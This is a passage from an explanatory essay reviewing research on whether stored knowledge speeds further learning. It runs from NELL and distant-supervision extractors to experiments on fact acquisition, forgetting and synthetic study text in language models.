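Mitchell and colleagues were more positive. They concluded that NELL was "successfully learning to improve its reading competence over time" and was using that ability to build a larger knowledge base. The first claim is probably true, although some of the improvement came from people and new software. The second is harder to accept as an account of NELL's growth, because growth slowed while its reading scores rose. NELL may have been improving while the remaining facts became harder to learn, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. In 2015 the team acknowledged that the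 number of high-confidence beliefs was growing more slowly.

They also acknowledged that agreement is not the same as truth, and said it was an open question when a system that becomes more consistent will also become more correct.

### The end of the run

NELL was still running in 2018 but seems to have stopped soon afterwards. On February 20, 2019, a member of the project's user group, *NELL*, asked whether there was an outage. On March 6, another user wrote that the server had been unavailable for a while. Neither message has a reply, and nobody has started a thread there since. The data platform Hugging Face hosts a copy of NELL's beliefs from iteration 1115, only 51 iterations after the last one in the team's growth figures.

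## How much did a larger knowledge base help, and what held the gain back?

NELL's reading tests couldn't fully separate the effect of what the system had learned from the effect of its developers' changes. Other experiments tested only the step of the loop where a program uses stored facts to read new text. Stored knowledge helped in most of these experiments, although people had often supplied the most useful part.

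### Facts as training examples

*Using Wikipedia to Bootstrap Open Information Extraction*, by Weld, Hoffmann and Wu, describes how Kylin, a University of Washington system, used facts to create its own training examples, so nobody had to label any sentences. Many Wikipedia articles have an infobox, a table in which volunteer editors list the main facts. If a university's infobox gave 1861 as its founding year, Kylin looked for a sentence in the article that mentioned 1861 and used it as an example of how writers state founding years. It trained a separate extractor for each relation on many such examples, then ran the extractors on articles that had no infobox.

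Kylin did poorly on most types of infobox because few articles used them. Only 44 articles had the performer infobox, for example. Kylin therefore also used examples from the related infoboxes for 1,201 people, 8,738 actors and 106 comedians. This improved its results for performers by 57 percent, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The comparison is a fair test of extra knowledge, but Wikipedia's editors had supplied that knowledge.

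Kylin also learned from statements that another program, TextRunner, had already extracted from about 100 million web pages. Kylin's extractors were trained on Wikipedia, where a birth date follows the person's name in brackets, so they could miss "Obama was born on August 4, 1961." Kylin searched TextRunner's statements for other ways to word the facts in the infoboxes, such as "was married to" for a spouse. Together with the borrowed examples, this raised recall for performers by 73 percent on Wikipedia and doubled it on the wider web.

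For one rarer type of infobox, recall rose by 1,755 percent, to about 19 times its starting value. Since recall can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at no more than about 5.4 percent. Weld and colleagues thought a fully automatic process might never be reliable enough to add facts to Wikipedia, and they designed an interface that invited Wikipedia's readers to check what Kylin had found.

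Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) applied a similar idea to a general database in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. Distant supervision means using known facts to label sentences automatically. If the database records that Steven Spielberg directed *Saving Private Ryan*, the program treats any sentence mentioning both as a possible example of how writers say someone directed a film. Some of these labels will be wrong, since a sentence about Spielberg defending the film in an interview doesn't say he directed it. The program relied on many sentences so that the useful wordings would outweigh the misleading ones.

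The database was Freebase, which volunteers had built partly by importing other collections. Mintz and colleagues used 1.8 million of its facts, covering 102 relations, and extracted 10,000 new ones from Wikipedia, about 68 percent of which were correct. That is roughly one correct new fact for every 270 known ones, far too few for a chain reaction, although a larger collection of text would have yielded more. The experiment showed that a database can replace hand-labelled sentences, but not how much worse the program would have read with a smaller database.

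### Facts as a check on new claims

Google's *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) used existing knowledge to judge whether a new claim was plausible. One set of programs extracted claims from web pages, and another used only Freebase to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The system then combined that estimate with the evidence from the pages.

For example, the extractors found two indirect hints that the ice hockey player Barry Richter had studied at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. These gave the claim a probability of only 0.14. But Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, and combining this with the hints raised the probability to 0.61.

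Across the whole collection, adding the Freebase estimates raised the number of claims with a probability above 0.9 from about 100 million, using the extractors alone, to about 271 million. This is the largest gain in any of these experiments, but it is a gain in the system's confidence. People hadn't checked the 271 million claims, and the system had learned its probabilities by comparing claims with Freebase, which was incomplete.

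The Richter example also shows a risk. His home town makes the claim more plausible, but it would also make the same claim more plausible for a neighbour who had actually studied in Boston. A system that relies on typical cases will accept some false claims because they are typical and reject some true ones because they are unusual, though unusual truths are often the ones worth reading about. If the system then adds the accepted claims to the database behind its estimates, it could drift in the same way as earlier extractors.

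### The net and the spots

Kylin and the Knowledge Vault got most of their background knowledge from people. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set out to test whether knowledge that NELL had acquired by reading could serve the same purpose. They called NELL a "macro-reader" because it relied on redundancy, and they built a companion, micro-NELL, to analyse sentences one at a time. Micro-NELL was supposed to learn that Bill Gates founded Microsoft from a single sentence that called him "Microsoft's founder" in passing.

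One part of micro-NELL dealt with Mitchell's sentences about Mary, who caught the butterfly with the net or with the spots. The program had to determine whether the final phrase described the catching or the butterfly. Nakashole and Mitchell (2015), in *A Knowledge-Intensive Model for Prepositional Phrase Attachment*, gave it several kinds of background knowledge. If "net", "caught" and "butterfly" had occurred at least three times as subject, verb and object in a collection of 500 million web pages, the program counted this as evidence that people catch butterflies with nets. Other facts, such as that a net is a device, came from hand-made dictionaries. The program learned how to weigh these clues from 20,801 phrases labelled by people and another 100,000 unlabelled ones.

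On 381 test phrases from Wikipedia, the method with background knowledge was right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for an established method that used only word counts from labelled phrases. On 293 phrases from the *New York Times*, it scored 84.3 percent against 80.9, a difference of 10 phrases. On the *Wall Street Journal*, where the labelled training phrases came from, the scores were 84.3 and 84.1 percent. Background knowledge seems to have helped most on unfamiliar text. However, the established method also lacked the 100,000 unlabelled phrases, so we can't attribute the whole difference to knowledge.

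Little of the improvement came from NELL. Carnegie Mellon University lists NELL's knowledge base among the sources of the improvement, but when Nakashole and Mitchell tried NELL's noun categories, they "did not perform well", possibly because of errors. The final version instead used categories from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings that people had compiled.

The researchers also tried counting any verb that linked the two nouns, so that "butterfly has spots" would be evidence that the spots belonged to the butterfly. But this also counted "butterfly can see spots", which doesn't show whose spots they are. The clue didn't improve accuracy, so they dropped it. They concluded that errors in background knowledge do harm, while gaps only limit how often the knowledge helps.

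### Where NELL's knowledge did help

NELL's categories were more useful for interpreting strings of nouns. *Machine Reading with Background Knowledge* (Nakashole and Mitchell, 2016) gives the example "Japanese astronaut Soichi Noguchi", which implies without a verb that Noguchi is a citizen of Japan. The program replaced each part with its NELL category, giving *country, profession, person*. It then looked up known people and countries in NELL and found that this sequence often expressed citizenship. This was distant supervision with a database that a machine had built largely by reading, and it let the program interpret the same sequence with unfamiliar names.

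The researchers compared this method with a version that ignored the categories and accepted any noun phrase in each position. They estimated precision from samples, and multiplying it by the number of facts found gives a rough count of the correct ones:

| Relation | Precision with categories | Correct facts with categories | Precision without | Correct facts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's job | 84% | 428,000 | 94% | 21,800 |
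| Person's employer | 85% | 64,200 | 66% | 16,600 |
| City's country | 75% | 1,140 | 30% | 160 |
| Team's coach | 98% | 170 | 55% | 5,020 |
| Person's university | 96% | 50 | 49% | 860 |

Precision was higher with NELL's categories for eight of the ten relations tested. For jobs, the categories also let the program find about 20 times as many correct facts, because a sequence such as *country, profession, person* is useless if each position can hold anything. But for at least four relations, including coaches and universities, the program found many more correct facts without the categories, but also made many more errors, so whether the categories are an advantage there depends on how much harm the errors would do.

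This is some of the best evidence that machine-read knowledge can improve reading. The researchers also built the method into NELL, so facts extracted with NELL's help could become training material for its next round. They didn't report whether the additions made NELL better at interpreting later text.

Yang and Mitchell (2019), in *Leveraging Knowledge Bases in LSTMs for Improving Machine Reading*, ran a cleaner comparison between knowledge a machine had gathered by reading and knowledge supplied by people. Their neural network labelled names and other expressions in a text as people, places, organisations and so on. For a word such as "Clinton", it looked up the possible meanings, including a town and a person, and weighed them against the surrounding sentence, so it could ignore the knowledge base when the context was clearer. In "Santiago is charged with murder", for example, a program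 that relied too heavily on its knowledge base would label Santiago a city instead of a person.

They measured accuracy with F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and averaged it over ten runs:

| Knowledge available | Where it came from | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.0 |
| NELL | mostly read from the web | 87.5 |
| WordNet | compiled by people | 87.3 |
| Both | both | 88.0 |

NELL helped slightly more than WordNet in this test, even though its errors had made it unsuitable for the butterfly sentences. The errors probably did less harm here because the researchers removed any NELL category with a confidence below 0.9, and the network could learn when to give the remaining categories less weight. A simpler network that couldn't adjust their weight to the sentence scored only 86.6 with NELL's categories.

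The gain is still small. NELL's categories for about 180,000 names and phrases let the network identify roughly 3 percent more of the expressions correctly. If a learning loop gained only that much from seven years of reading, the loss of easy facts would cancel it out. The benefit also shrank on a second, larger collection, where the network had more labelled training text. There, both knowledge bases together raised F1 only from 85.9 to 86.4. NELL also recognised a smaller share of the expressions in that collection, 57 percent compared with 65 percent in the first.

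Event extraction, finding words that report events such as attacks or elections, improved more. The score rose from 65.4 to 69.7, but the researchers describe adding only WordNet, a hand-made dictionary, for this task. An earlier micro-NELL method had raised the best comparable score by a similar amount, from 64.2 to 68.7, and its main advance did not rely on a knowledge base. Yang and Mitchell (2016), in *Joint Extraction of Events and Entities within a Document Context*, attribute their results to interpreting events and their participants together across a whole document. For example, a mention of a bomb in one sentence can help show that "strike" in the next means an attack. Neither gain shows that NELL's beliefs improved event extraction.

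### Facts that few documents mention

NELL's help was limited partly because its knowledge base held very little about most entities. Nakashole and Mitchell cite a figure of 1.34 facts per entity, often little more than a category. They thought this sparsity limited what any reading program could gain from it. A program that relies on redundancy has trouble filling such gaps by reading more.

Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005) explained the difficulty in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction* by comparing extraction to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball carries a name, which may be correct or an error, and common names appear on many balls. A name drawn repeatedly is more likely to be correct, but how much more likely depends on the total number of balls drawn.

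Suppose a program searches for cities. Its patterns match each of 1,000 well-known cities nine times on average, each of 1,000 small towns once on average, and each of 1,000 false names once on average. About 91 percent of its matches are correct, which sounds reliable. If a group contains N names with an average of m matches each, the number we should expect to see exactly k times is:

N × mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

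This gives the following results:

| Times found | Well-known cities | Small towns | False names | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 368 | 368 | 50% |
| 3 | 15 | 61 | 61 | 55% |
| 5 | 61 | 3 | 3 | 95% |

If the program accepts only names it has found at least five times, it will get about 945 of the well-known cities and very few errors, but only about 4 of the 1,000 towns. If it accepts every name it finds, it will get most of the towns and just as many false names. No threshold can separate towns from errors, because the two occur equally often.

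Doubling the amount of text doesn't help if the new documents are like the old ones. After the doubling, the well-known cities average 18 matches, and the towns and false names average 2. A name found five times was 95 percent likely to be correct before, but is now only about 50 percent likely, because a well-known city would almost always have turned up more often. NELL's phrase module did not adjust for this effect, since it required four matching patterns no matter how much text it had searched.

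Downey and colleagues found that their model estimated probabilities much better than a formula like Snowball's, which also ignored the size of the collection. Better estimates can keep a program from trusting rare names too much, but it needs other evidence, such as a careful reading of the sentence, to identify which ones are real. Careful reading depends on background knowledge, and the program has little knowledge of rare things because the text seldom mentions them.

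### Facts that everybody knows

A fact can be rare in text because hardly anybody knows it or because everybody does. Lenat had made this point with examples, and Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a very large collection of web text, "murdered" occurred about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. A program that estimated how often things happen from these counts alone would rate murder as seven times as common as blinking.

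Reporting bias differs from a shortage of text, because the word "murdered" appears often and most of the sentences containing it may be true. A program could extract them all correctly and still end up with a badly distorted picture of ordinary life. It might then use that picture to choose between two readings of a new sentence, as the Knowledge Vault used Freebase, and select the more dramatic one.

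The gaps that Nakashole and Mitchell found in their sources seem to result from such omissions. The sources lacked the facts that loud music is more likely in a bar than in a hospital and that a street can be in a city but not inside a car. Knowledge of this kind would help with sentences like Bar-Hillel's.

A program might work out some unstated facts by combining several things it has learned. Michael and Valiant (2008) tested this in *A First Experimental Demonstration of Massive Knowledge Infusion*. Their program learned rules from half a million sentences and then tried to guess a deleted word from the rest of a sentence, for 268 different words. The baseline used only nearby words and their parts of speech. The full version also chained common-sense rules, so that one rule could use another's conclusion. For example, one rule might infer from "scalpel" that a sentence involves a surgeon,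 and another might guess from this that the missing word is "patient".

Chaining the rules produced a measurable improvement over the baseline. This matters for the loop because the program had learned the rules from text, and errors could easily have built up as one rule relied on another. But the test used words that writers had included and the researchers had then deleted. The program could learn to restore "patient" because many other sentences about surgeons contain it. It would have had few such examples for a fact that writers almost never state.

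## Do language models learn new facts faster when they know more?

Michael and Valiant's program learned by guessing missing words. Language models learn similarly, but they predict the next word and do so across trillions of words of text. Their knowledge depends on their parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine their predictions, rather than on a knowledge base. Suppose a model in training reaches the sentence "The editor of *Oppenheimer* was Jennifer Lame" and gives "Jennifer" a low probability. The training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the name more likely. After enough adjustments, the model will give the name when asked who edited the film.

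Pretraining is a model's initial training on a huge collection of text, and continued pretraining is further training of the finished model on new documents. A model can also answer questions about a document in its prompt, but this doesn't change its parameters, so it can't use the document once the prompt is gone.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, compared the two ways of using a document. They took the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which were mostly too recent for Meta's Llama-2 models to know about. They then tested two sizes of the model, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on questions about the articles:

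| Correct answers | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, without the article | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Before training, with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| After training on the articles, without the article | 27.6% | 41.7% |

The smaller model went through the articles ten times and the larger one five times. The smaller model could eventually predict the articles almost perfectly, yet it still couldn't answer most of the questions, partly because articles rarely state a fact in the form a question asks for. For example, the *Oppenheimer* article says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in a sentence that doesn't include the film's title.

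A language model can understand a page without retaining what it says. Background knowledge might help a lot with understanding but very little with retention, and only what the model retains can help it with later pages. Cyc and NELL didn't have this problem, because they could store a fact exactly once they had extracted it.

### Learning where to look

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied retention in a very small model, with 44 million parameters. They invented 64,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The model trained on short biographies that stated these facts in varying words and order. In the standard run, it saw about 32 biographies of each person. The tests used wordings it had never seen for that person.

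The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned what kinds of answers to expect, for example that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Its accuracy then stayed near zero for a long time before it started to learn which city went with which person. The length of this flat stage was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the flat stage, the model was learning which earlier words to use in its predictions. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier word affects the next prediction. To predict where James Frida Zhu was born, the model has to use his name, and not just the words "is a native of". When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from scratch but supplied the attention patterns of a model that had already passed this stage, the flat stage disappeared.

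This is good evidence that something a model learns from text can speed up its later learning of facts. But the model learned a skill, which it needs to acquire only once. The effect is more like the threshold that O'Reilly and colleagues found among students than a chain reaction.

In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues divided the 64,000 people into groups and trained the model on one group after another, which is close to a direct test of whether learning speeds up. Learning did speed up, with later groups easier to learn than earlier ones, probably because the attention patterns kept improving. The advantage shrank when the researchers changed groups many times early in training. It ended when they reduced the learning rate to very low values, so that each training step changed the parameters very little.

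However, the model forgot the earlier groups, and it forgot faster than it learned. A system can therefore learn each new batch faster than the last without retaining more facts in total. For a self-reinforcing loop, the system must retain old facts long enough for them to speed up the learning of new ones.

Existing knowledge also hindered learning. As soon as the model had learned about the people in its training data, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. A finished model trained on new people lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly.

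### More pretraining, same speed

Larger experiments have tested whether models learn faster after reading more. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared published copies of the model OLMo, saved during pretraining after it had read about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers resumed pretraining from each copy and inserted 120 short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or reworded. After each exposure, they measured how much more probable the correct completions of test sentences had become.

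Each exposure produced a small jump, which then partly faded. The jumps were no larger in the copy trained on nine times as much text. Learning rates normally fall during pretraining, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers repeated the test with the same rate for all three copies and got the same result. If we use the amount of training text as a rough measure of knowledge, the exponent a in the growth equation dK/dt = cKᵃ is about zero here.

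The version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters learned more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. A larger model usually also knows more after reading the same text, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of size from that of knowledge. But more reading didn't help a model of fixed size learn more from each exposure, so size is the likelier explanation.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the model had read nothing about this government of Mars. Lenat claimed that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, and a model that has read more about chemistry and football has no obvious advantage in learning the politics of an imaginary planet. The result is therefore strong evidence against a general speed-up from reading more, but weaker evidence against a speed-up from knowing related things.

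Chang and colleagues also found a regular pattern in forgetting. If R is the share of the gain that remains and t is the number of training steps since its peak after the last exposure, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

Here a is the rate of forgetting, not the exponent in the growth equation. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Forgetting slows over time, but a gain can still disappear completely if the fact doesn't come up again in time. The researchers suggest that a model may never learn a rare fact, however long it trains, because each gain fades before the next exposure.

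Models trained on more text can know more without learning faster, because a larger and more varied collection repeats more facts often enough for the model to retain them.

### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reported that reading more can even slow learning down. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, the parts of a model that seem to store most of its facts. Each layer has a large set of stored entries and combines them in different amounts for each word. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly a layer uses its entries:

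entropy of a layer = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first entry's share of the total use, p₂ is the second entry's share, and so on. A layer that used four entries equally would have an entropy of 1.39. If one entry accounted for 97 percent of the use and the other three for 1 percent each, the entropy would be 0.17.

Entropy fell steadily during OLMo's pretraining. Training makes the largest changes to the entries a model uses most, so Kim and colleagues argue that a model with low entropy keeps overwriting the same entries. It then has trouble storing new facts and keeping old ones.

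They tested this by training copies of OLMo, from four points in its pretraining, on about 205,000 medical abstracts. Into this text they mixed 130 passages about invented subjects, 70 of them in ten different wordings and 60 only once. They measured learning as the percentage improvement in the model's score on the invented facts, and forgetting as the percentage drop on six general tests. The table gives their results for the version with 1 billion parameters, at their main learning rate and at a quarter of it:

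| Pretraining steps before the test | 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, main rate | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| Learning, quarter rate | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Forgetting, main rate | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| Forgetting, quarter rate | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

At the main rate, the copy with the most pretraining learned a quarter less than the copy with the least. The reported figures imply that the two copies began with almost the same score on the invented facts, so a higher starting score doesn't explain the difference.

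At the lower rate, however, the last copy learned slightly more than the first, although Kim and colleagues say that later copies did worse across all their settings. One possible reason for the decline at the higher rate is that OLMo finished pretraining at a very low learning rate, and the sudden return to a high one disrupted the last copy more than the others. The increase in forgetting is more robust, since it appears at both rates.

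The link between entropy and learning is also less certain than their correlation of 0.94 suggests, because any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining would correlate. A better test was to alter the finished model so that it made more use of the least-used half of its entries. The altered model learned more and forgot less, which supports the explanation, but it still didn't do as well as a copy from the middle of pretraining.

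Neither Chang's group nor Kim's found that more pretraining made a model learn new facts substantially faster. They disagree only about whether it slows learning, which seems to depend on the settings.

### Children speed up, models don't

Vocabulary shows a similar pattern. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say. It modelled a child's odds of saying a given word as proportional to age raised to the power κ. Each month of experience counts equally if κ is 1, and later months count for more if κ is higher.

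Frank estimated that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3. If κ is 10.6, aging from 20 to 24 months multiplies the odds by about 7, compared with 1.2 if κ is 1. He then trained versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ values clustered around 1.

By another measure, the models' avoidable error fell by the same fraction each time the training text doubled. Each doubling requires twice as much new text as the one before, so the models gained less and less from each additional word.

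This doesn't prove that knowledge speeds up learning in children, because their memory and processing speed also improve as they grow. A model's hardware doesn't mature in this way, so comparing children with models can't separate the effects of knowledge from those of biological maturation. Frank also measured how words are learned rather than facts. Still, his results are more evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't make a model a faster learner.

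### Facts that a model half knows

The most encouraging results seem to come from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often questions and answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first asked the model each question using ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

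They then trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts for up to 50 passes. It learned the known facts much faster. Its performance on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones.

By the end, the model had learned all the facts, but training on the unknown ones made it much less accurate on other questions. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had once answered reliably fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

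Later work found similar differences in speed. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) taught models to match medical terms with their identifiers in a database. Early in training, models learned 21.1 percent of the pairs they already partly knew per pass, and 9.7 percent of the others. They finished learning the partly known pairs by the tenth pass but were still learning others up to the twentieth.

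*Autolearn* (2026) also reports the largest gains on facts that a model partly knew. Accuracy improved on some facts that were new to the model too. After three passes, it had risen from near zero to 54 percent on a question about graphene, but it reached only 6 percent on one about "banana galaxies."

These findings mostly show that a model needs less training to finish learning a fact it already partly knows. A model that has already seen Paris described as the capital of France, for example, needs less training to say so reliably. For "the more you know, the faster you learn" to hold in the sense of compounding, knowing one fact has to help a model learn a different one. Neither Gekhman's experiment nor the comparison in *Latent Knowledge* tests this.

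A known fact is also likely to be about a more famous person or place, which appears in many contexts in the model's training data. That familiarity, rather than the stored answer, may make the fact easier to learn. To separate the two effects, researchers could lightly train one copy of a model on half of a set of invented facts, leave another copy untaught, and then train both copies on the full set.

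### When a new fact spreads

Prior knowledge also affects what else changes when a model learns something. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used another model to help write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to nonsense. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords. One that ended in "vermilion" claimed that people gather in the centres of hurricanes and associate joy with that colour.

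The researchers trained versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama on one text at a time, usually including it in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. They then gave the model unrelated sentences to complete. After training on the hurricane text, the model sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They measured this effect by dividing the keyword's probability in such sentences after training by its probability before training.

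The less expected the keyword had been, the more it spread. The effect was strong when the model had given the word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its original text, and weak above that. Three spaced exposures were enough to produce the pattern. The pattern was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt without training on it, so the problem comes mainly from storing a fact rather than reading it.

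The researchers also reduced the spread by adding explanations that led up to the surprising word in smaller steps. The median reduction was 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text. This suggests that a model that knows enough to expect a new fact may be able to store it without damaging what it already knows, even if it doesn't learn the fact faster.

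That could matter a great deal over many rounds of learning. NELL's mistakes produced bad patterns, which led to more mistakes. A language model can learn falsehoods even when every text it learns from is true, if it gave the facts in them a low enough probability beforehand.

### Practice before reading

Jiang and colleagues found a way to improve retention without giving the model any extra material. The usual method was to train on documents first, then on questions and answers about some of them. With this method, the smaller Llama-2 model scored 30.3 percent on the film questions. Jiang and colleagues reversed the order. They trained the model on questions about 1,720 other films, then on the same questions together with the articles, and finally on the test articles.

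The smaller model's score rose to 45.4 percent in the results table (48.1 in the paper's introduction), and the larger model's rose from 46.4 to 62.7 percent. Both methods used the same articles and questions, so extra facts can't explain the improvement. The model seems to have learned how people would later ask for the information, which helped it store the information in a usable form.

Practice on questions without the matching articles helped much less. The smaller model scored 28.6 percent, barely more than the 27.6 percent it got from reading alone, while the larger model went from 41.7 to 49.7 percent. The larger model may already have been good enough at reading to benefit from seeing only the questions.

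This is a real improvement in learning from text, and practice in one subject also helped with documents from another. But the practice required thousands of suitable questions, which the researchers had another language model write. They gave the model only one course of practice and didn't test whether it could use what it had read about films to learn still faster.

The form of the text also mattered in later experiments. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repeated copies of one statement with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The varied examples made the fact easier for the model to use. A model might therefore seem to learn faster because its training text is better, rather than because it knows more.

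### Changing only the background knowledge

Most of these experiments change something other than relevant background knowledge, or change several things together:

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: small and large OLMo | Size, and probably knowledge | The larger model learned faster |
| Chang and colleagues: early and late OLMo | Nine times as much text | No clear difference |
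| Kim and colleagues: early and late OLMo | Six times as much text | Slower learning, or about the same at a low learning rate |
| Gekhman and colleagues: known and unknown facts | Whether the model already had the answer | Known facts were faster |
| Jiang and colleagues: practice before or after reading | Order of training | Practice first worked better |

A cleaner test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of extra text, with that text relevant to the next document for only one copy. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) comes closest. It first tested a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with questions about the background knowledge needed for a set of documents. The model answered 43.8 percent correctly. After continued pretraining on textbooks that a language model had written about the missing topics, it answered 54.5 percent correctly.

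Adding background then substantially improved what the model learned from the documents themselves. Prerequisite knowledge, which a reader needs to follow a document, helped most with questions that required an inference. Looser contextual knowledge helped most with plain facts. The prerequisite texts contained the answers to the inference questions no more often than the contextual texts did, so their advantage on those questions didn't come from giving away more answers. Shared wording could still explain part of the gain on plain facts.

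This is the best evidence for Lenat's idea, and it is compatible with the flat results from OLMo's pretraining. Training on nine times as much general text may not help a model learn facts about an imaginary government, while a few chapters on the right subject make a related document much easier to learn from. If so, knowledge speeds up learning within a subject but doesn't automatically help with other subjects.

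Whether reading the background is worthwhile also depends on its length. Suppose the background for a subject is ten times as long as a typical document and doubles what the model retains from each document. Ignoring any value the background has in itself, the model would learn more from it than from spending the same time on additional documents only if it helped with more than ten documents. A chain reaction would also need the documents to supply the background for later ones, but here the researchers identified what was missing and provided textbooks to fill the gap.

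## Can a language model improve itself in repeated rounds of reading?

A language model wrote the textbooks in that last experiment, so a model might be able to prepare study material for itself. People who want to remember a chapter usually put it in their own words, ask themselves questions about it and work out what follows from it. A language model can study in a similar way by writing restatements, questions and inferences from a document in its prompt, then training on them. Researchers call training text written by a model synthetic text.

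The sentence about the editor in the *Oppenheimer* article leaves out the film's title. A model that reads the article could write "Jennifer Lame edited *Oppenheimer*" and "Who edited *Oppenheimer*? Jennifer Lame." Training on these sentences should help the model recall the fact when asked.

If a model that has learned more also writes better study material, it could repeat the process and learn more each time. But most experiments have stopped after one round.

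### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads an article and lists the important people, places, concepts and other items in it.
2. For every pair and every group of three items on the list, GPT-4 goes back to the article and writes a text about how they are related.
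3. A smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trains on all of these texts, mixed with some general web text.

A list of 20 items gives 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short article can produce a great deal of study text. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals contained. Yang and colleagues then tested Llama on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers:

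| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| After training on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Before training, with a search tool for the articles | 60.4% |
| After training, with the search tool | 62.6% |

Training on the study text improved the model about 80 percent as much as letting it look things up. Training on the original articles alone made it slightly worse than no training at all. Simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph, and Yang and colleagues stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

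Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the study text doubled, so the last 228 million tokens added only about as much accuracy as the 114 million before them.

GPT-4 could answer only 51.3 percent of the questions without the articles, so not everything Llama learned can have come from GPT-4's existing knowledge. But GPT-4 was much better at reading than Llama, and it was given each article to work from as it wrote. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach "does not yet enable bootstrapping", because one model wrote the text and a different one learned from it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment, again with GPT-4 as the writer.

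### The limit of rewriting

A language model can learn more from a rewritten article than from the article itself, even though rewriting adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model that treats facts as links between items. Suppose an article says on one page that Anna works for Ben and on another that Ben owns the local newspaper. A language model might memorise both facts without connecting Anna to the newspaper. A study text about Anna and the newspaper would state the connection directly.

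In this model, rewriting can eventually link any two items that a chain of facts in the original connects, but no others. If the links are random and there are very many items, the share of pairs that it can link is:

share of pairs = (1 − ρ)², where ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here λ is the average number of items that each item leads to directly, and ρ is the probability that a chain of links starting from one item soon runs out. The arithmetic is the same as for a chain reaction, with λ as the multiplication factor. If λ is 1.5, ρ is about 0.42, and rewriting can link 34 percent of the pairs. If λ is 3, ρ is about 0.06, and rewriting can link 88 percent.

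A model that keeps studying the same documents will therefore stop learning once it has worked out everything they imply. Learning Reader had the same limit when it made deductions from its stories.

The formula also suggests how knowledge could speed up learning. A real model can combine a document with what it already knows, which adds links. If background knowledge raised λ from 1.5 to 3, the model could infer more than twice as many connections from the same document. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and real facts aren't linked at random, but a model that knows more could plausibly learn more from each page.

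### Models that choose how to study

EntiGraph uses the same method to study every document, but in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), the model chooses how to study each one. It first reads the document and suggests ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline or comparing a new concept with a familiar one. It then carries out each suggestion as a separate piece of writing. In one version, the researchers also tell the model what kind of test to expect, and it generates likely questions before suggesting ways to study.

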